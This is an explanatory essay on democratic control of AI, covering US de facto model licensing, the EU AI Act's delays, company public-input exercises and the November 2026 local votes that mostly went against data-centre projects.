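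The disagreement probably arises because Biswas's people never lose the ability to check, however long they go without doing it, while Hila's do. The quality of the AI is also fixed in the simulation, whereas real models keep improving. That improvement makes unchecked use less dangerous on any given task, but it also gives people less practice at catching errors. If the ability to check fades, a professional body that waited ten years to require checking might find few members able to do it.

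### Is the same story repeating?

Sanders and Schneier think that AI is following the path of social media. Twenty years ago, they write, social media companies promised to give ordinary people a voice, but the technology "ended up controlling us". AI companies now make similar promises. They compare the present with 2006, when Facebook opened to the public and millions of people joined a free service that earned money from their attention and personal data. Most people who use AI also use it for free, and the companies that provide it have the same incentives.

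Later events support this point. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. It also has income from 100 million paying users, which Facebook never had on that scale, but more than nine in ten ChatGPT users still pay nothing.

They may exaggerate how entrenched AI already is. They wrote in December 2025 that about half of Americans used AI daily. In the Gallup survey a year later, only 20 per cent of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada used it at least once a day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. The two figures cover different age groups, and the higher one may include AI built into other products. Still, many young people in these countries could give up chatbots without much trouble.

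Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different reason to think there is still time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may help researchers find new drugs sooner, but trials on patients still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to make the trials faster rather than protect such delays for their own sake. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

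If they are right, hospitals and courts may see what AI does before they come to rely on it, which Collingridge thought was seldom possible. But organisations that are slow to adopt AI will probably be slow to remove it too. The argument also fits organisations better than individuals, since a billion people took up a chatbot in under four years without reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The comparison is reassuring about the pace of change, but it also suggests that AI could become very hard to give up, as electricity is.

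*Why do we need social singularity?* adds that forecasts of gradually increasing dependence on AI tend to include only the processes that make matters worse, and leave out the people who would organise against them. Biswas's simulation has this limitation because its 400 people, unlike real colleagues, cannot meet and agree on a rule.

### Choices that still look open

It is probably too late to decide whether chatbots should be in general use, because 1.2 billion people use one of them every week. Societies have more room to decide how chatbots work and who is responsible for them. Sanders and Schneier list several such decisions that they think societies got wrong with social media.

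Sanders and Schneier want regulators to require AI companies to let people take their stored history to a rival. Such a rule is easier to introduce before companies build their products around keeping the data. The main difficulty is privacy, because a history that moves easily is also easier to steal or hand over by mistake.

Another question is who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product, so the protection may not apply. Sanders and Schneier mention Air Canada, which had to honour a promise made by its customer-service chatbot. Companies that expect to pay for such mistakes have a reason to prevent them, but they may also make their chatbots refuse harmless requests.

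Sanders and Schneier also suggest that American states tax AI companies and spend the money on job training, schools and health services. A tax would help pay for the harm without changing the products, and companies might pass some of it on to their customers. Employers and schools can decide for themselves which work people must check or do without AI, and they can do so while they still have staff who know how to do that work.

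The last choice is which AI to use. Switzerland has released a public model called Apertus, which Sanders and Schneier encourage people to try, and Singapore and Indonesia are also building public alternatives. People can switch to a public chatbot one at a time, whereas whole groups of friends would have had to move to a public social network at once. But a public chatbot will attract users only if it can compete with commercial models that improve every few months.

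## What can the public decide about AI today?

People who prefer a public chatbot can switch to one, but their choice does not settle whether companies should build more powerful AI, or on what terms. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted on *60 Minutes* that nobody had elected him. Axios later reported, in November 2026, that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand certain decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding that view and wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

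Sam Altman of OpenAI uses similar language. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he told a podcast in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Altman worries that a handful of companies will decide how AI affects everyone else, and that people who fear AI will give up too much liberty for safety. He disagrees with Amodei's calls for more regulation.

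Both men conflate human control of AI with public control. An AI system that does exactly what one chief executive wants is under human control, but the public has no say over it. Altman wants social choices to steer AI but does not say who would make them, and "democratic processes" could mean anything from a treaty to a survey.

The journalist Garrison Lovely answered Amodei the next day. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," he writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). He argues that a democratic process would have to start with whether to build such a technology at all. Amodei told an interviewer in September that he could imagine joint oversight by several elected governments, but that it "would be the work of years". Amodei has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027.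 If he is right about both, such AI could arrive before the oversight is in place.

Nobody voted for the car or electricity either, but their makers did not think they might wipe out humanity, as Lovely says Amodei thought AI might when he chose to build it. Lovely's guess about how a vote would go is less well supported. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 68 per cent of American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Many people seem to want stricter rules for AI without wanting to stop it.

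### Washington's unwritten licence

The American government has already stopped a company from offering an AI model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licenses. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on selling sensitive goods abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

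This arrangement does well on the three tests of control when applied to the government. Officials can decide within days, companies comply, and the same officials can reverse a decision, as they did after 19 days. The public has much less control. Voters choose the president, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help somebody use it. But voters need to know the standard a model has to meet to judge whether officials apply it fairly or favour one company over another.

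Congress could write that standard into law. The bill closest to Lovely's question is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason objects that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

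Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would override some state laws. The company promised to rewrite the passage on state laws. A court hearing would protect firms from a vindictive official, and Amodei has said that a government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. But an imminent catastrophe is hard to prove for a model that nobody has used yet. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee before it is widely used, and the bill would leave the government to prove them.

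Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of some AI bills. The president can still veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The states have moved faster. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that year. State rules can affect people elsewhere, because anyone can read a safety plan published for Californians. But these rules are vulnerable to federal action. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year block on state AI rules, but that December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

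### Europe postpones, Britain proposes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest set of binding rules on AI. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The duties for these "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

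The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Elected bodies can evidently revise the Act quickly. They banned a product that hardly anyone would defend, but delayed rules that thousands of employers and banks would have to follow. There was a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. But recruiters will keep installing hiring software in the meantime, and each firm that does will have a reason to ask for more time in 2027.

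Britain has no general AI law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles first. An agreement among the main AI powers would reach much further than a British law. But if those powers cannot agree, British voters will have waited a year or more for a rule that Parliament could have passed on its own.

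### What companies did with the public's advice

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It then set up a small staff team to continue the work, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should respond in disputed cases. OpenAI found that the answers mostly agreed with its written rules, and it changed some of the rules where they differed.

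Anthropic's 2023 consultation of about 1,000 Americans on its model's principles has led to less follow-up. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. Amodei said in February that elected governments might one day contribute, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". Most legislatures are slow, but Anthropic had already consulted 1,000 people without one, so this is a weak reason to leave the public out. Anthropic could let such a group write a few clauses that stand unless the company publicly overrules them, which is level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' ladder.

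Lovely goes further, writing that these exercises ask people how they would adjust the AI but never whether it should exist. The companies also choose when to ask, and none of them has promised to follow the answer.

### Why voters could say no to a data centre

Companies can release AI models without local permission, but they need it to build the data centers that run them. Opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude, as The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* points out, but they can go to a council meeting about new construction. American local governments usually decide what people may build on a piece of land. In many places, residents can also collect signatures to put a question on the ballot or to overturn a council decision.

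After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause on data centres, communities around the country took up local ballot measures as an alternative, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens initiated more than half of the measures on the November 2026 ballot.

On 3 November, supporters of limits on data center development won 40 of 41 local votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses among the measures that passed. Voters also rejected four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 votes were only advisory, so supporters of limits won 31 of the 32 that had legal force.

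The pollster Alex Lundry used a wider definition and counted 47 measures, of which the side favouring limits won 46. In *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), he reports that this side received 73 per cent of roughly 260,000 votes, cast by about one in a thousand American adults.

Pierson's account of politics helps explain how the opponents won. An industry can stop a federal law that citizens want by blocking it at any one of many stages. When a company needs permission to use land, though, residents are the ones who need to win only once.

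Neighbours also avoid some of the difficulties that Olson described, because there are few of them, they can meet, and each has a lot to lose. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked non-supporters what one-off tax rebate would win their support for a local data centre, and the median answer was $10,000. In the earlier example of a privacy law, each user had $10 a year at stake. The survey answers are hypothetical, and people may name a high price to show how strongly they feel, but there would still be a gap even if they exaggerated a good deal.

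The AI industry's political groups spent millions on candidates, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that they struggled to turn this money into victories.

### Whether the votes will hold

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres that need more than 25 megawatts, with about 80 per cent in favour. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there. In 2025 the city had changed its zoning to allow data centres, and that December it had given Prologis a zoning certificate. Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued, saying that it had spent more than $42 million and that the city could not apply the ban to a project it had approved. Residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the certificate (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

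Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter rules in October, but its planners approved a data centre in November because the developers had applied under the old rules. A court may well side with Prologis for the same reason, in which case the Trenton vote would block future large data centres but not Prologis's.

More than 25 New Jersey towns had banned data centres by August, and two of them faced lawsuits (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). Some local governments have more legal power to do this than others. Researchers at Caltech found that Texans and Michiganders support a statewide ban to a similar degree, yet twelve Michigan counties have banned data centres and only one Texas county has. Texas counties have very little power over land use.

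A town that votes against a data centre may only send it to another town. Local opposition begins to affect the AI industry only when many places refuse at once, and there are signs of that. Opponents stopped at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*. Democrats who campaigned against the building boom also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The new governor of Texas wants to halt construction until the state has passed laws on water, electricity and property rights. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to impose limits hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

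| Lever | Who can decide | Whom it binds | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing and export controls | The president and the Commerce Department | Any AI company that officials single out | The same officials, within days |
| Bills in Congress | Congress and the president | Nobody until one passes | A later Congress |
| State laws | State legislatures and governors | Companies that do business in the state | The state; Congress could override it |
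| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, as each duty starts | The same bodies |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that choose to join | Nobody yet | The governments that join |
| Companies' public-input exercises | The company | Nobody | The company |
| Local land-use votes | Voters in a town or county | Builders there, perhaps not those with permits | The same voters |

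### Electricity bills or AI?

The November votes were not clearly a verdict on AI. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the answers cannot show which one people had in mind. Lundry thinks that voters were worried about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it they could see.

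The Pennsylvania surveys are the best evidence that AI was not the main cause. Between the spring of 2026 and the later survey, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose by 12 percentage points to 61 per cent, while their views of AI did not change. Unchanged views of AI are unlikely to explain such a fast rise in opposition.

The reasons people give are consistent with this. In a Gallup poll, half of those against a local data centre mentioned its use of resources such as water and power, 20 per cent mentioned the cost of living and 14 per cent said they disliked AI in general, according to The Washington Times (2026). The blogger Andy Masley notes that 13 per cent had more specific worries about AI. Between 14 and 27 per cent of opponents therefore mentioned AI at all, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

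Concern about electricity bills also explains only part of the opposition to data centres. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, 66 per cent of whom expected a nearby data centre to raise electricity prices. Those people were much less likely to support one, but accounting for their other beliefs removed about half of that link. The effect people expected on nearby quality of life mattered almost three times as much as any other factor. The public was evenly divided on data centres in that survey, but opinion has since become more negative. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that, between January and August 2026, the share of Americans who call data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50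 per cent, and the share who call them mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

The LessWrong post *The American people really hate data centers* takes the opposite view. It concludes that physical effects cannot be the main objection, because Americans now like the idea of a data centre nearby even less than that of a coal plant, which does far more harm to its neighbours' health. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre. But people can fear something they have never lived beside, and a new data centre can raise bills across a whole region. Masley blames the opposition on years of alarming news coverage, some of it wrong, which would explain strong feelings in places with no data centre.

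The side favouring limits averaged 76 per cent of the vote where the ballot wording included "data center" and 64 per cent where it did not. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects in general. About three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected it. This suggests that voters objected to data centres in particular, more than to industry or a lack of public hearings. The results provide little evidence of whether voters want AI to slow down, though a shortage of data centres could slow it anyway.

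### Why nobody holds back alone

A town that refuses a data centre gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs, and many towns find that acceptable. AI companies and national governments stand to lose more by holding back, because a rival may take what they give up. Dafoe's account of competition fits AI much better than it fits social media.

AI companies have already abandoned some of the restraint they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Critics saw this as a broken promise. The company could reply that pausing alone would only have given the lead to less cautious firms. Both can be right, because a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is hard to keep when stopping lets them get ahead.

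Whether companies could stop together depends on their incentives. If each would rather pause as long as the others do, as in a stag hunt, a pledge that takes effect once everyone has signed might be enough. If each would rather keep going whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody would have to enforce the pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all publicly backed calls for greater caution in 2026, which would fit a stag hunt. But these statements don't bind them, and a company that privately meant to race would say the same.

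Even companies that sincerely wanted to wait would have trouble doing so, because each, like the hunters, would need to trust all the others. If a firm has five rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to keep its word, it sees only a 33 per cent chance that all five will, so it carries on. Rivals who agree to delay their products may also be breaking competition law. A government can remove both problems by ordering everyone in its territory to wait.

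Governments then face the same choice with one another. American officials who slow their own companies cannot be sure that China will do the same, and training a model is easier to hide than a missile test. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol addressed a similar fear with trade bans on non-members. Similar bans might work for advanced chips, which few firms can make. At least the United States and China would have to agree, and they are the two countries with the most to lose if the other cheats.

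### The case against putting technology to a vote

The most common objection is that voters often have their facts wrong. Politicians and many others have repeated a claim that data centres raised electricity bills by 267 per cent. Masley traces the figure to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. No household's bill rose by that much because of data centres. But better information might not change many votes. Masley reported that support for a data centre rose by 31 points when people learned it would recycle its water, then withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that the document he had shared framed the survey results deceptively.

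Officials also misjudge public opinion. Local leaders in Andover Township, New Jersey, planned to welcome a data centre, but after residents shouted them down, they banned data centres. The mayor said he had been "naive" about how people would react.

Local votes also leave out people who would benefit. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 5,000 residents $100 in noise and spoiled views, or $500,000 in total, and would be worth $1 to each of ten million people elsewhere. It is in the residents' interest to vote no, but if every town does the same, the country loses something worth twenty times its cost. The usual remedy is to share the gain with the town, which could be expensive for data centres. The University of Virginia calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, and 22 per cent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million each.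 By comparison, Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, is to cost about $1 billion. Residents there did not wait for an offer of payment before removing the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

A vote that comes late can waste a lot of money. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Developers who fear the same outcome will build where nobody can vote, or demand a higher return for the risk. Voting before construction avoids this. Grove City, Ohio, requires voters' approval for future projects above a certain size.

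Most of these objections apply to a show of hands on a single building or question, and they are weaker against a panel chosen by lot that hears from engineers and neighbours before it decides. Nobody can predict the technology's effects, though, so the panel would still want a way to revisit its decision. Swiss voters created one in 2005 by approving a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended each time it was about to expire.
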